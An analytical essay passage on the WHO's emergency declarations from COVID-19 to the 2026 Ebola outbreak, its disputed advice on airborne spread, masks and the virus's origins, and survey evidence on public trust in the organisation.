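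The committee had much less reason for doubt when it met again on 30 January. China had 7,711 confirmed cases, almost 14 times as many as on 23 January, though some of the increase probably came from better testing. The WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020) reported 83 cases in 18 other countries. The committee now advised that the outbreak was a PHEIC, and Tedros declared one the same day. The committee believed countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. It also praised China at length and did not recommend any restriction on travel or trade.

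The day after the declaration, the United States went further than the WHO had recommended and announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. But most governments did much less than the committee had urged. The Independent Panel found that only a minority began comprehensive measures, and that a large number of countries took concerted action only in March, when hospitals were filling up.

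On 11 March, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries, the WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic. This had no legal effect, because the Regulations did not then use the term. The Panel reports that many people had not understood that a PHEIC was already the WHO's highest level of alert, and that calls for it to use the word "pandemic" were growing. Governments that had done little since January began to act at around the same time. The word may have prompted some of them, but the rising number of patients would have been hard to ignore anyway.

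In May 2021 the Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by the committee's first meeting, on 22 January. It said that the declaration had taken "too long", in a statement carried by Global Issues' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures* (2021). It put much of the blame on the Regulations, which it described as a conservative instrument that did more to constrain rapid action than to help it, with their confidentiality rules and their emphasis on what states should not do. It also thought the WHO should have told countries to assume that the virus spread between people until there was evidence that it did not. (The WHO's later judgements on how it travelled through the air are a separate dispute.)

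The Panel acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. Even if the Panel was right about 22 January, the WHO declared the emergency only eight days late, and another 41 days passed before it announced a pandemic. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". An earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had responded to it, and most did not respond to the declaration of 30 January.

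According to the Panel, governments did not act because they did not appreciate the threat or know what to do about it, and because waiting seemed to have fewer drawbacks than acting while the danger was uncertain. The second reason is the problem of the action threshold again, because the WHO could tell governments that the risk was high but could not change how they weighed it against the drawbacks of acting.

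Countries that acted early seem to have relied more on their own experience. The 2003 epidemic of SARS, a related disease, had led several governments in east and south-east Asia to set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak. Some countries began their response before their first case. The Panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those which recognised the threat early did much better than those which waited. It chose the countries partly for their good or bad results, so the review cannot show how much early action helped, but it does suggest that a government's preparations mattered more than exactly when the WHO declared an emergency.

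### Mpox: the Director-General overrides a majority

In 2022 the Director-General used his power to disagree with the committee. Mpox, a viral disease then called monkeypox and familiar in parts of Africa, had begun to spread in dozens of countries where it had rarely appeared before. The Emergency Committee met on 23 June and advised that the outbreak was not a PHEIC. By the time it met again on 21 July, reported cases had risen from about 3,000 to about 16,000, in some 75 countries and territories. The members could not agree, and two days later Tedros declared a PHEIC. He told reporters that nine members had been against it and six in favour.

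The opponents pointed out that nearly all patients were men who had sex with men, that few had died, and that cases seemed to be levelling off in some of the countries with the most. They feared that a declaration would increase the stigma these men faced and send people at little risk looking for scarce vaccine. Supporters replied that the outbreak met the definition, that official counts were probably too low, and that there was a duty to use every available tool to help the affected communities.

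Tedros sided with the minority because the disease had spread rapidly around the world through new modes of transmission that scientists did not understand well enough, and because he judged that it met the criteria in the Regulations. He declared the emergency even though the WHO rated the global risk as moderate.

His reading of the definition is easy to defend. The disease had appeared in dozens of new countries within three months, which is extraordinary in the usual sense of the word and clearly counts as international spread. Several of the opponents' arguments concerned the effects of a declaration, which are not part of the definition. Stigma, for example, might have been a good reason not to declare an emergency, but it didn't affect whether the outbreak met the definition.

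In this episode, the experts were divided, and an official appointed by governments made the choice. His right to make it came from his office, like a central bank governor's, so "rule by experts" describes the procedure poorly. People who dislike the arrangement object to one appointed official's discretion, and more expertise on the committee would not remove that objection.

### Ebola in 2026: a declaration before the committee met

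In May 2026 Tedros declared a PHEIC without waiting for the committee. On 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed that an outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) was Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa (2026). Uganda confirmed two imported cases on 15 and 16 May. Tedros made the declaration on 17 May, according to the date on the WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), although the regional office gives the date as 16 May.

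The declaration relied on the paragraph of the Regulations that applies when the Director-General and the affected governments agree. The DRC then had only eight confirmed cases, with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Tedros gave several reasons for expecting many more. Laboratories had found the virus in eight of the first 13 samples, health workers were dying, and the two patients in Uganda had no apparent link to each other. The virus had no approved vaccine or treatment, and the affected region was insecure, with a highly mobile population.

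The WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the committee first met on 19 May, two days after the declaration, and agreed with the Director-General. Its agreement is weaker support than the same advice would have been before the declaration, because members who disagreed would have had to contradict him in the middle of an emergency. If he had waited for the committee and it had given the same advice, the declaration would have come only two days later. But nobody could have known on 17 May that the members would agree so quickly, since the committee of January 2020 had taken eight days to advise a declaration.

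The advice on travel changed after the committee met. On 17 May the WHO told all other countries not to close their borders, saying that closures had "no basis in science". It warned that they would push travellers towards unmonitored crossings and could damage local economies. Epidemiologists can test the first claim, but whether the economic damage is worth bearing is partly a value judgement. The temporary recommendations of 22 May were more modest, stating only that, at the time of issue, the WHO did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries.

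The committee met for the second time in August. It praised Uganda, which had found no new cases since 16 July, but called the epidemic's continuing growth in the DRC a matter of "grave concern", according to the WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By the committee's third meeting, on 17 November, the DRC had reported 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to the WHO (2026). Tedros accepted the committee's advice the next day and kept the PHEIC in force.

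He issued updated recommendations on 25 November. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported that they called for faster trials of vaccines and treatments and more intense efforts where Ebola was still spreading. By then the count had passed 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths.

The WHO declared a PHEIC for the outbreak in the DRC two days after laboratory confirmation, compared with 30 days after it first heard of the cases in Wuhan, but a very large epidemic still followed in the DRC. This isn't a fair test of early declarations, because the diseases and places were so different, and the epidemic might have been even larger without the alarm. But it is a reason not to treat the date of the declaration as the main failure in 2020. The WHO identified insecurity as the greatest obstacle to the response in the DRC. Of the 720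 deaths reported in the three weeks before the November meeting, 452 happened outside treatment centres, among people the response had reached too late or not at all.

### What states changed after COVID-19

The World Health Assembly adopted amendments to the Regulations in June 2024. They took effect for most states on 19 September 2025, and the WHO's *International Health Regulations* page lists them as applying to 182 of the 196 states bound by the Regulations. Some of the other states had rejected them. The timetable was a year longer for four states that had rejected an earlier set of amendments in 2022.

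The best-known amendment created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an event must already be a PHEIC, and a communicable disease must be its cause. The disease must also meet four further conditions:

- It is spreading widely in several states, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or there is a high risk of this.
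- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or there is a high risk of this.
- It requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The Director-General also decides whether a PHEIC is a pandemic emergency, after considering the committee's advice. In the Ebola declaration he found that the epidemic was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, and the committee later agreed.

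The new level responds to the confusion of early 2020, when many people were waiting for the word "pandemic", although the committee had asked for a level below the PHEIC. It doesn't give the WHO stronger tools, because the articles on temporary recommendations apply equally to a pandemic emergency and any other PHEIC. Governments may also come to treat an ordinary PHEIC as the lesser alarm and wait for the higher one. The phrase "high risk" reduces that danger by allowing the Director-General to act before a pandemic has developed, but only if he is willing to do so.

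Other amendments were less conspicuous. The WHO now "should", rather than "may", share information about an outbreak over a government's objections when the risk is serious enough. States must name a national authority to coordinate their work under the Regulations, and the WHO must help them get access to vaccines and other medical supplies in an emergency. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, wrote that the changes gave the WHO no new powers.

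The US government had once taken a similar view. In a June 2024 press release, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*, the State Department said the amendments maintained "full respect for sovereignty of individual states". By July 2025 a new administration was in office and the United States was leaving the WHO. New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reported that the United States formally rejected the amendments on 18 July. The US health department argued that they would allow the WHO to order lockdowns and travel restrictions around the world.

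That argument is wrong about the text of the amendments, which still defines a temporary recommendation as "non-binding advice" and keeps the principle that states have a sovereign right to make their own health laws. The rejection is also a sign of how much control states keep.

States also negotiated a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. It deals mainly with preparing for pandemics and sharing medical products. To address the fear of WHO rule, one clause states that nothing in the Agreement gives the WHO's staff, including the Director-General, "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies, or to require specific actions such as travel bans, vaccine mandates or lockdowns. The Agreement could open for signature only after the Assembly had adopted an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens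 and the benefits of research on them.

### Whether this answers the fear of unelected rule

The Director-General had no power to impose a lockdown before the Agreement, so the clause does not take away any power to give orders. It may still be useful. In 2022 governments submitted more than 300 proposed changes to the Regulations, including one to delete the word "non-binding" from the definition of a recommendation. People who read that proposal had good reason to worry about where the negotiations might lead. States dropped it, and the clause makes it harder for anyone to claim later that states had quietly accepted binding recommendations.

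A critic might answer that formal orders were never the main concern, because WHO advice serves as a benchmark for national measures and can influence a government that is free to ignore it. Suppose a health minister closes schools and tells parents that he is following the WHO. The parents can vote against him but not against the WHO, and he has given them the impression that the decision was made elsewhere. They can fairly cite the clause and reply that he was free to refuse. But the clause does not show whether the advice was good or how much it influenced him.

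The amendments also leave the Director-General's discretion over declarations almost unchanged. He can still declare an emergency against the advice of most of his committee, as he did in 2022, or before it has met, as he did in 2026. This is a much smaller power than closing a border, but a declaration may frighten other governments into imposing travel and trade restrictions that harm the affected country, even though the WHO usually advises against them. An affected state may propose that the Director-General end a PHEIC, but the decision remains his.

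Holding the Director-General accountable for the power to declare an emergency would depend mainly on whether outsiders can see how he used it. The amended Regulations help somewhat by requiring him to tell all states who sat on the committee and what its views were, and to supply the evidence behind his recommendations. In 2022 Tedros went further and announced how the members had split, so anyone could compare his reasons with those of the majority he had overruled. If every Director-General had to do the same, critics could judge each decision for themselves, which would be more useful to them than another assurance that the WHO cannot order lockdowns.

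February 2020 suggests the opposite worry, that governments can ignore the WHO too easily. The WHO gave good advice that month, but it would be the expert/boss fallacy to conclude that the WHO should therefore have had the power to make governments follow that advice. A defender of compulsion would also have to show why the Director-General was entitled to decide what each country should give up.

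The Pandemic Agreement attaches one legal consequence to the Director-General's determination of a pandemic emergency. It would apply only to drug manufacturers that had already joined the agreement's supply scheme and signed contracts with the WHO. These companies would have to offer the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation.

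## The WHO's disputed judgements on airborne spread, masks and origins

A declaration of emergency obliges governments to do very little, so the WHO's influence in a pandemic depends mostly on whether people believe it. During COVID-19 it denied that the virus was airborne, said there was no evidence that the public would benefit from masks, and relied on China for much of what it knew about how the outbreak began. These problems had different causes, although critics often treat them as a single failure of expertise. An expert body can be mistaken about the facts, or it can wait for more proof than an emergency allows. It can also give a scientific reason for advice that really rests on policy, such as the need to save scarce supplies, or depend on a government for evidence that the government would rather withhold. Better scientists might have been right about airborne spread in March 2020,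 but they could not have made China release its data.

### Transmission through the air

Infection-control specialists traditionally divided the particles that people breathe and cough out into droplets and aerosols. Droplets, more than about 5 micrometres across, supposedly fall within a metre or two, so people can protect themselves by keeping their distance and washing their hands. Aerosols are smaller and can float across a room. People also need ventilation to protect against them, and health workers may need respirators, which filter air much better than surgical masks do.

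On 11 February 2020 Tedros told a press conference that the new virus was airborne. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021) recount in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* that he soon apologised for using "the military word" and explained that he had meant droplets. On 28 March the WHO posted "COVID-19 is NOT airborne" on Twitter. According to the WHO's *FACT CHECK* (2020), the droplets that carry the virus are "too heavy to hang in the air".

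The WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a scientific brief dated a day later, was much more careful than the tweet. It noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne spread, but that aerosols might spread the virus during some hospital procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe. One laboratory experiment had found the virus in aerosols after three hours, but a powerful machine had produced them, so the WHO doubted that much could be learned from the result about coughing, and it called for further studies. This evidence shows at most that nobody had yet established airborne spread, but the tweet told the public that it did not happen.

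Lidia Morawska, an aerosol scientist in Australia, organised a petition of 36 experts and sent it to the WHO on 1 April. Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 and Airborne Transmission*, describe a tense conference call two days later and a written reply on 16 April. The WHO maintained that airborne spread was "predominantly opportunistic and mainly limited to aerosol generating procedures". When the group protested, a WHO official replied that they had misunderstood, because WHO guidance had allowed for aerosols in hospitals since 10 January. This did not address the group's argument that the virus could also spread through the air outside those procedures. The account comes from one side of the dispute, but it quotes the WHO's replies.

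On 6 July the group published an open letter, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020), backed by 239 scientists, according to QUT (2020), Morawska's university. They wrote that studies had shown "beyond any reasonable doubt" that people breathe out viruses in particles small enough to stay aloft. At typical indoor air speeds, a 5-micrometre particle would travel tens of metres while falling from a height of 1.5 metres. The physics was strong, but it could not by itself show how many COVID-19 infections such particles caused.

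The next day Benedetta Allegranzi, who led the WHO's work on infection control, said some evidence of airborne spread was emerging "but it is not definitive", according to KPBS (2020). Two days later, the WHO conceded in *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020) that short-range aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out". It added that droplets and contaminated surfaces could also explain the outbreaks at choir practices, restaurants and fitness classes that had suggested aerosol spread.

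The WHO applied an uneven standard of proof in that document. It acknowledged that no report had directly demonstrated infection from contaminated surfaces, yet it considered surfaces a likely route because researchers had often found the virus on them and related viruses spread that way. Nobody had directly demonstrated infection by ordinary exhaled aerosols either, but the WHO asked for much more research on that route. No study had recovered live virus from air samples, which justified some caution about aerosols but hardly justified confidence about surfaces.

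The WHO was also wrong to treat infection at close range as a sign of droplet spread. Most infections did happen at close range, with 78% to 85% of the clusters in the Chinese data inside households. But aerosols, like cigarette smoke, are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so infection at close range cannot show that droplets are responsible, as Greenhalgh and colleagues point out.

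Greenhalgh and her co-authors trace the mistake partly to the choice of advisers. Most members of the WHO's main advisory group on the subject were hospital doctors who specialised in infectious diseases and were reluctant to rely on evidence other than randomised trials. No aerosol scientist co-authored the WHO's guideline on preventing infection or the evidence review it commissioned. Greenhalgh and her co-authors had already argued for airborne spread, so they are not neutral, but their explanation fits the documents. The advisers were real experts, and a layperson checking their impressive credentials would have found nothing wrong, but they came from the wrong field for a question about how particles move through air.

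In the WHO's defence, much of the medical world agreed with it. Two journals rejected the open letter before a third accepted it, and a reviewer for one of them called the evidence "very weak". Australian, British and Canadian guidance matched the WHO's in March. But the WHO's March brief also recorded that the main American and European disease-control agencies recommended airborne precautions for anyone caring for COVID-19 patients, and Japan's government accepted airborne spread early on. The criticism therefore does not depend on hindsight, since some health authorities were more cautious than the WHO at the time.

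The delay probably did most harm where national authorities turned the droplet theory into rules. In June 2020 Quebec's director of public health forbade health workers to wear N95 respirators except during a few designated procedures. The nurses' union challenged the rule at a labour tribunal and won in March 2021, when the judge criticised the public health institute's expert for "false arguments". More than 100 health professionals, mostly with backgrounds in infectious diseases, then publicly disputed the ruling. Greenhalgh and colleagues do not show that Quebec would have acted differently if the WHO had. Buchanan and Keohane think outsiders must be able to challenge a global body, but while the nurses could go to a tribunal, the closest Morawska's group came to a hearing was a conference call.

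The WHO published guidance on ventilation in March 2021, and in May it changed its web page on transmission to acknowledge airborne spread, according to CIDRAP, an American infectious-disease news service. In 2022 the WHO's departing chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said it should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier "based on the available evidence" and that the delay had "cost the organisation", as The Independent reported in *World Health Organisation chief admits key error it made at start of Covid outbreak*.

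The WHO gave its official explanation in April 2024, after more than two years of consultation with a group that included Morawska. On its account, scientists in different fields had been using the same words for different things. The WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens that transmit through the air* (2024) drops the 5-micrometre dividing line and uses one name, "infectious respiratory particles", for particles of every size. It defines "airborne transmission" as inhaling them at any distance. Medical Xpress' *WHO clarifies terminology for air-transmitted pathogens* (2024) quotes Jeremy Farrar, by then the WHO's chief scientist, as saying the old categories had been "to some degree, false dichotomies".

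Doctors usually kept "airborne" for diseases that spread over long distances, so a doctor could read the WHO's March 2020 tweet as a narrower claim than most people did. But the WHO also wrongly said, in ordinary words, that the droplets were too heavy to hang in the air, and the medical meaning of "airborne" does not excuse that mistake.

The consultation did not settle what hospitals should do. If small particles infect people at short range, full precautions might mean respirators, and sometimes special rooms, for everyone at risk. The participants warned that this would have large financial and legal consequences and raise questions of fairness between countries. The same problem existed in 2020. An official who saw only a one-in-ten chance that aerosols mattered should still have told people to open windows, because that costs almost nothing. Recommending respirators for every health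 worker was a much harder decision during a worldwide shortage. The WHO treated "is it airborne?" as a single question with one burden of proof, so it delayed advice on ventilation as well as on respirators. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, a 2025 paper, also treats the delay as a missed opportunity for precaution, and attributes it largely to disagreement between disciplines over how to evaluate evidence.

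### Masks for the public

At the end of March 2020, Mike Ryan, head of the WHO's emergencies programme, told CNN that there was "no specific evidence" that mass mask-wearing had any potential benefit (quoted in Morawska and colleagues). The WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020), issued on 6 April, kept to this position and added a second reason, that medical masks were scarce and health workers needed them most.

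The two reasons are compatible, since a mask might help a nurse who spends all day with patients and do little for someone walking in a park. But weak evidence is a scientific reason, while reserving masks for nurses is a decision about who should bear a risk. Many people also hear "no evidence of benefit" as "evidence of no benefit", and would then naturally wonder why nurses wanted masks so badly. The shortage was no reason to advise against cloth masks, since wearing them does not reduce hospitals' supply.

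The American and European agencies handled a similar shortage better. According to the WHO's own March brief, they recommended airborne precautions for staff treating COVID-19 patients and accepted medical masks as a substitute if respirators ran short. A nurse who read this would know that respirators protected her best and that she might have to use a medical mask because of a shortage.

On 5 June the WHO changed its advice. Tedros said that "in light of evolving evidence" governments should encourage the public to wear masks where the virus was widespread and distancing was difficult, according to Medical Xpress' *Wear masks in public, says WHO in new coronavirus advice* (2020). The June guidance listed updated information on spread by people without symptoms among its main changes. If people can infect others before they feel ill, telling only the sick to wear masks is not enough. In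 July the WHO reported that estimates of transmission before symptoms ranged from 6.4% of secondary cases in a Singapore study to as much as 44% in a modelling study.

The evidence had changed, but less than Tedros's phrase suggests. The WHO acknowledged in July that early data from China had already suggested that people without symptoms could infect others. It cited the same analysis of 75,465 cases that it had used in March to argue against airborne spread. It also called fabric masks "prudent", which implies a precaution taken before there is proof. By that standard it could have recommended them in April, since cloth masks cost just as little then. The main problem with the early advice seems to be that the WHO demanded too much proof.

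A more serious accusation is that the WHO knew masks worked and denied it to protect supplies. If so, it lied, and presented a policy reason as a scientific one. Greenhalgh and colleagues observe that the droplet theory made the worldwide shortage of protective equipment seem less urgent, and that the WHO issued its fact check when it thought some countries were being too cautious with scarce equipment. This makes it plausible that the shortage affected which evidence officials found convincing, but it does not show that they disbelieved what they said. The WHO had also stated the supply problem openly.

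The mistake about aerosols also weakened the new advice. Health Policy Watch reported that Donald Milton, an American aerosol researcher, complained that the July brief recommended masks only within a metre of other people. He called this "very bad advice" for enclosed, poorly ventilated spaces. If the virus stays in the air of a closed room, someone sitting three metres away needs a mask too.

### The origin of the virus

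To establish the origin of the virus, the WHO needed evidence that only China could provide. It had already relayed Chinese findings in the first weeks of the outbreak. *WHO haunted by January tweet saying China found no human transmission of coronavirus* (Givas, 2020) reported that on 14 January 2020 the WHO tweeted that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". The tweet attributed the claim correctly, and a WHO official told reporters the same day that limited spread between people was possible. Chinese experts confirmed such spread six days later, but by then millions of people could have read a government's unverified claim under the WHO's name.

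The public could not tell whether the Emergency Committee's praise for China later that month was an expert assessment or diplomacy, so they had reason to discount it, along with later praise of any government. This was a problem even if the praise was necessary. Its defenders usually argue that the WHO needed China's cooperation and could not force it, so it may have had to flatter China to get access. Nobody can know what bluntness would have achieved.

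In Wuhan in early 2021, a joint mission of Chinese and international scientists investigated where the virus came from. Their March report rated a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely" and spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely". Tedros responded that the mission had not examined the laboratory hypothesis thoroughly enough and that its members had struggled to get raw data. He was right, because a team that cannot see a laboratory's records may have good reasons to doubt that the virus came from it, but "extremely unlikely" expresses more confidence than the team's access could support.

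The WHO then set up a standing group, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), whose 27 members reported on 27 June 2025. According to Global News, they wrote that most of the "available and accessible published scientific evidence" supported spread from animals, possibly bats or an intermediate host, but that they could not conclude exactly when, where or how the virus first entered people. They found no scientific evidence that the virus had been deliberately manipulated in a laboratory and then leaked, according to The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID's origins are hampering our ability to prevent the next pandemic* (2025).

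Tedros listed what China had not provided despite repeated requests, in remarks that CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* quoted:

- hundreds of viral sequences from people infected early in the pandemic
- more detailed information on the animals sold at Wuhan's markets
- information on the work done at laboratories in Wuhan and on their biosafety conditions

Other governments had intelligence reports on the question, and the WHO had not seen those either.

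Tedros concluded that "all hypotheses must remain on the table". This is compatible with SAGO's judgement, because a hypothesis can remain open even if it is less likely than its rival. But his statement made it easy to read the report in opposite ways. The Conversation's article stressed the support for an animal origin, while Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) stressed the gaps and quoted a critic who thought the report added "almost nothing" to the work of a few independent investigators.

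The missing data limit even the cautious finding. Testing the leak hypothesis would require laboratory records, and scientists can publish only on material they can get, so the balance of published papers may understate the case for a leak. The withheld information about market animals could equally have strengthened the case for an animal origin. SAGO's scientists seem to have reasoned well about the data they had and said plainly what was missing.

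The WHO's inability to compel disclosure is a good defence against the charge that it failed to find the answer, but it doesn't excuse the praise or a confident rating based on restricted access. Even without inspectors, the WHO can publish a list of what it asked for and did not receive, as Tedros did in 2025. If it had done this in early 2020, governments would at least have known how much of its information came from one interested party. A stronger legal duty to share data would help only if someone could enforce it, and states have shown little willingness to let WHO inspectors into their laboratories.

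States also control the WHO's money. By 2020 compulsory membership dues covered less than a fifth of its budget, and most of the rest came from voluntary contributions that donors tied to specific purposes. In April 2020 the United States, then the largest donor, suspended its funding and accused the WHO of helping to cover up the outbreak in China. The WHO therefore had reason to fear both offending China, which held the data, and seeming too friendly to it. In 2022 member states agreed to work towards raising dues to half of the core budget. This might make the WHO less vulnerable to a single donor, but it would not improve its access to data. Funding also does not easily explain the WHO's mistake about aerosols.

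### Whether admitting uncertainty loses trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that admitting uncertainty has only a small effect on trust. This is evidence against defending the WHO's confident tone in March 2020 on the grounds that the public would have lost trust in it had it sounded unsure. The paper reports four experiments and a field trial on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all. People read short news-style texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration. Some texts gave only a figure, while others added a numerical range or a verbal warning that the figure was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust only slightly, and verbal warnings reduced it somewhat more. People's prior beliefs about a subject affected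 how far they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that set out risks, benefits and gaps in the evidence. British participants found the balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines as trustworthy as the persuasive one, and the balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy. In both experiments, people who began neutral or hostile, the group a health agency most needs to reach, trusted the balanced version more.

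A Canadian experiment more closely resembles the WHO's problem in early 2020. Participants read about a fictitious micro-organism in tap water whose danger was uncertain. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, reports that they expressed marginally higher trust in a government that presented it as a potential risk and recommended precautions.

In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues and by Kerr and colleagues, participants read a text and gave an opinion on it. Neither team tested how people react when confident advice they have followed for two months changes, so the experiments cannot show how much trust the WHO lost by changing its position on masks or aerosols. They do weaken the excuse for sounding so certain beforehand.

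Open disagreement between experts may damage their credibility more than shared uncertainty does. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes research in which people read about a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. Sources tended to seem less credible when half the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when all of them agreed that it was uncertain. Other studies in the review found that disagreement did no harm, or even raised trust. In April 2020 the WHO could have agreed with Morawska's group that nobody yet knew how often the virus spread through the air. Instead it rejected their petition, and by July, 239 scientists were contradicting it in public.

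## How trust in the WHO moved from 2020 to 2026

Trust in the WHO collapsed among Republicans in the United States during COVID-19. There is little evidence that it collapsed elsewhere, partly because most of the available polls began after the pandemic started and so didn't measure trust beforehand.

### The estimated fall across 40 countries

The main evidence for a worldwide fall in trust comes from Guo, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of COVID-19 on public confidence in the World Health Organization*. They used interviews conducted between 2017 and 2020 for the World Values Survey, a long-running study of people's beliefs. About 63% of the 44,775 people in their sample, which covered 40 countries, had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the WHO. The researchers conclude that the pandemic lowered that share considerably.

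Guo and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed. Suppose confidence in the WHO rose from 60% to 62% in a country with few cases and fell from 58% to 50% in a country with many. Subtracting the first change from the second gives an estimated effect of the worse outbreak of −8 − 2 = −10 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if confidence in the second country would also have risen by 2 points had its outbreak been mild.

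Instead of sorting countries into two groups, Guo and colleagues gave each one a severity score, based on its reported cases in 2020 as a share of its population. After they adjusted for differences in age, education, religion, interest in politics and so on, their main result was an odds ratio of 0.54. Odds are the share of people who have confidence divided by the share who do not, so it takes three steps to see what the ratio does to a figure of 63%:

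- The odds at 63% are 0.63 / 0.37, or about 1.70.
- Multiplying by the ratio gives 1.70 × 0.54, or about 0.92.
- Odds of 0.92 correspond to a share of 0.92 / (1 + 0.92), or about 48%.

Confidence fell by 15 points, a large drop. But the figure of 0.54 does not mean that confidence almost halved, which would have left it at 34%.

The 15 points are a difference between countries one point apart on the severity score, not a change between 2019 and 2020. One point is one standard deviation, a measure of how much countries typically differ. In the raw answers, 59.1% of those who answered before 2020 had confidence in the WHO, compared with 75.5% of those who answered during 2020. Suppose confidence rose that much in a country of average severity. Under the paper's ratio, a country one point worse that also started at 59% would have ended at about 62%. The paper's main result is therefore compatible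 with confidence rising in both countries.

The rise in the raw answers is no more reliable than the estimated fall, because the people who answered in 2020 mostly lived in different countries from those who answered earlier. According to the fieldwork dates in the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, from the German social-science archive GESIS, only seven countries had all their World Values Survey interviews in 2020: Canada, Ethiopia, Iran, Myanmar, Tajikistan, Ukraine and Zimbabwe. In seven others, including New Zealand and Singapore, interviews began in 2019 and continued into 2020. Interviews ended in the United States in May 2017 and in China in October 2018. Of the people who answered in 2020, 52% lived in rural areas, compared with 30% of those who answered earlier. People in the countries surveyed later may already have had a better opinion of the WHO before 2020.

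Difference-in-differences requires data from before and after an event, and hardly any country in this study had both. Guo and colleagues compared the link between severity and confidence in countries surveyed early with the same link in countries surveyed late. Any other difference between the two groups could have produced the result. The paper reports that leaving out the United States made little difference, with a ratio of 0.57. That check cannot show how Americans reacted to the pandemic, because they were surveyed three years before it.

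The severity score is also a problem because it counts cases over the whole of 2020, while interviews ended on 6 February in Tajikistan and on 3 March in Myanmar, before the virus had spread widely in either country. Official counts also depend on how many people a country tests. When Guo and colleagues used deaths instead of cases, the ratio was 0.82, which would lower confidence from 63% to only 58%. They found a much larger effect, a ratio of 0.35, for interviews from April 2020 onwards, but according to GESIS's dates, at most four countries could have supplied those interviews.

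The 2009 flu pandemic in Switzerland is better evidence that an outbreak can reduce trust in the WHO. Researchers there tracked public trust from the start of the outbreak until a year later. Guo and colleagues report that trust fell in almost every institution, and especially in the WHO, which had started from a fairly high level.

### What people said during the pandemic

Pew Research Center's *How people around the world see the World Health Organization* (2020) covered 14 advanced economies between June and August. In the median country, 63% of adults said the WHO had done a good job of dealing with the COVID-19 outbreak. In Britain, 64% said this of the WHO, while 46% said it of their own country.

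Other surveys gave broadly similar results. *Risk communication during COVID-19*, a study of seven European countries, found that 59.8% of respondents trusted the WHO's information on the disease and 15.5% did not. Confidence in the WHO was above 70% in most of the 17 countries and territories in *Understanding Vaccine Hesitancy in the Context of COVID-19*. *In the COVID-19 pandemic, who did we trust?* covered eight countries and found that people gave global health organisations an average trust score of 7.0 out of 10, slightly below the 7.3 they gave national ones.

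In the 2020 Wellcome Global Monitor, a very large survey about science, only 48% of people thought the WHO based its decisions about COVID-19 on scientific advice, according to LabOnline's *Public trust in scientists rose during the pandemic*. Even fewer, 41%, thought their national government did. People could approve of the WHO's work in general and still suspect that politics affected its decisions.

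The European survey gives some support to Guo and colleagues' explanation that people lose confidence in the WHO when their own country suffers. Distrust was highest in France and Italy, the two countries the pandemic had hit hardest. But the lowest ratings came from places that fit the explanation poorly. Only 19% of South Koreans and 24% of Japanese told Pew that the WHO had done well, although by that summer both countries had far fewer deaths per person than Britain or Spain. In the 17-country survey, confidence was 48% in Hong Kong and 22% in Taiwan, which is not a WHO member.

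Resentment of China is a more likely reason. Japan's deputy prime minister had attacked the WHO for its closeness to China, a country that nearly nine in ten Japanese viewed unfavourably. The WHO's public praise for the Chinese government may therefore have damaged trust in it in East Asia more than any of its scientific mistakes did. The polls do not establish this, but they do show that people can judge a scientific body by the governments it is close to.

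### The United States

Americans' opinion of the WHO's work improved during the first year of the pandemic. The share who said it had done a good job rose from 46% in spring 2020 to 53% that summer and 55% in February 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *4 facts about Americans’ views of the World Health Organization*.

The average combined very different views from the two parties. In summer 2020, 70% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans said the WHO had done a good job. The gap had been nearly as wide in the spring, so Republicans had formed their views early.

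*Decline in trust for health agencies* (2022), by the polling company SurveyMonkey, found that Americans' trust in the WHO fell 18 percentage points between March 2020 and January 2022. The poll also covered American health bodies. The table shows the share of people who trusted each body in 2020 and 2022.

| Body | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
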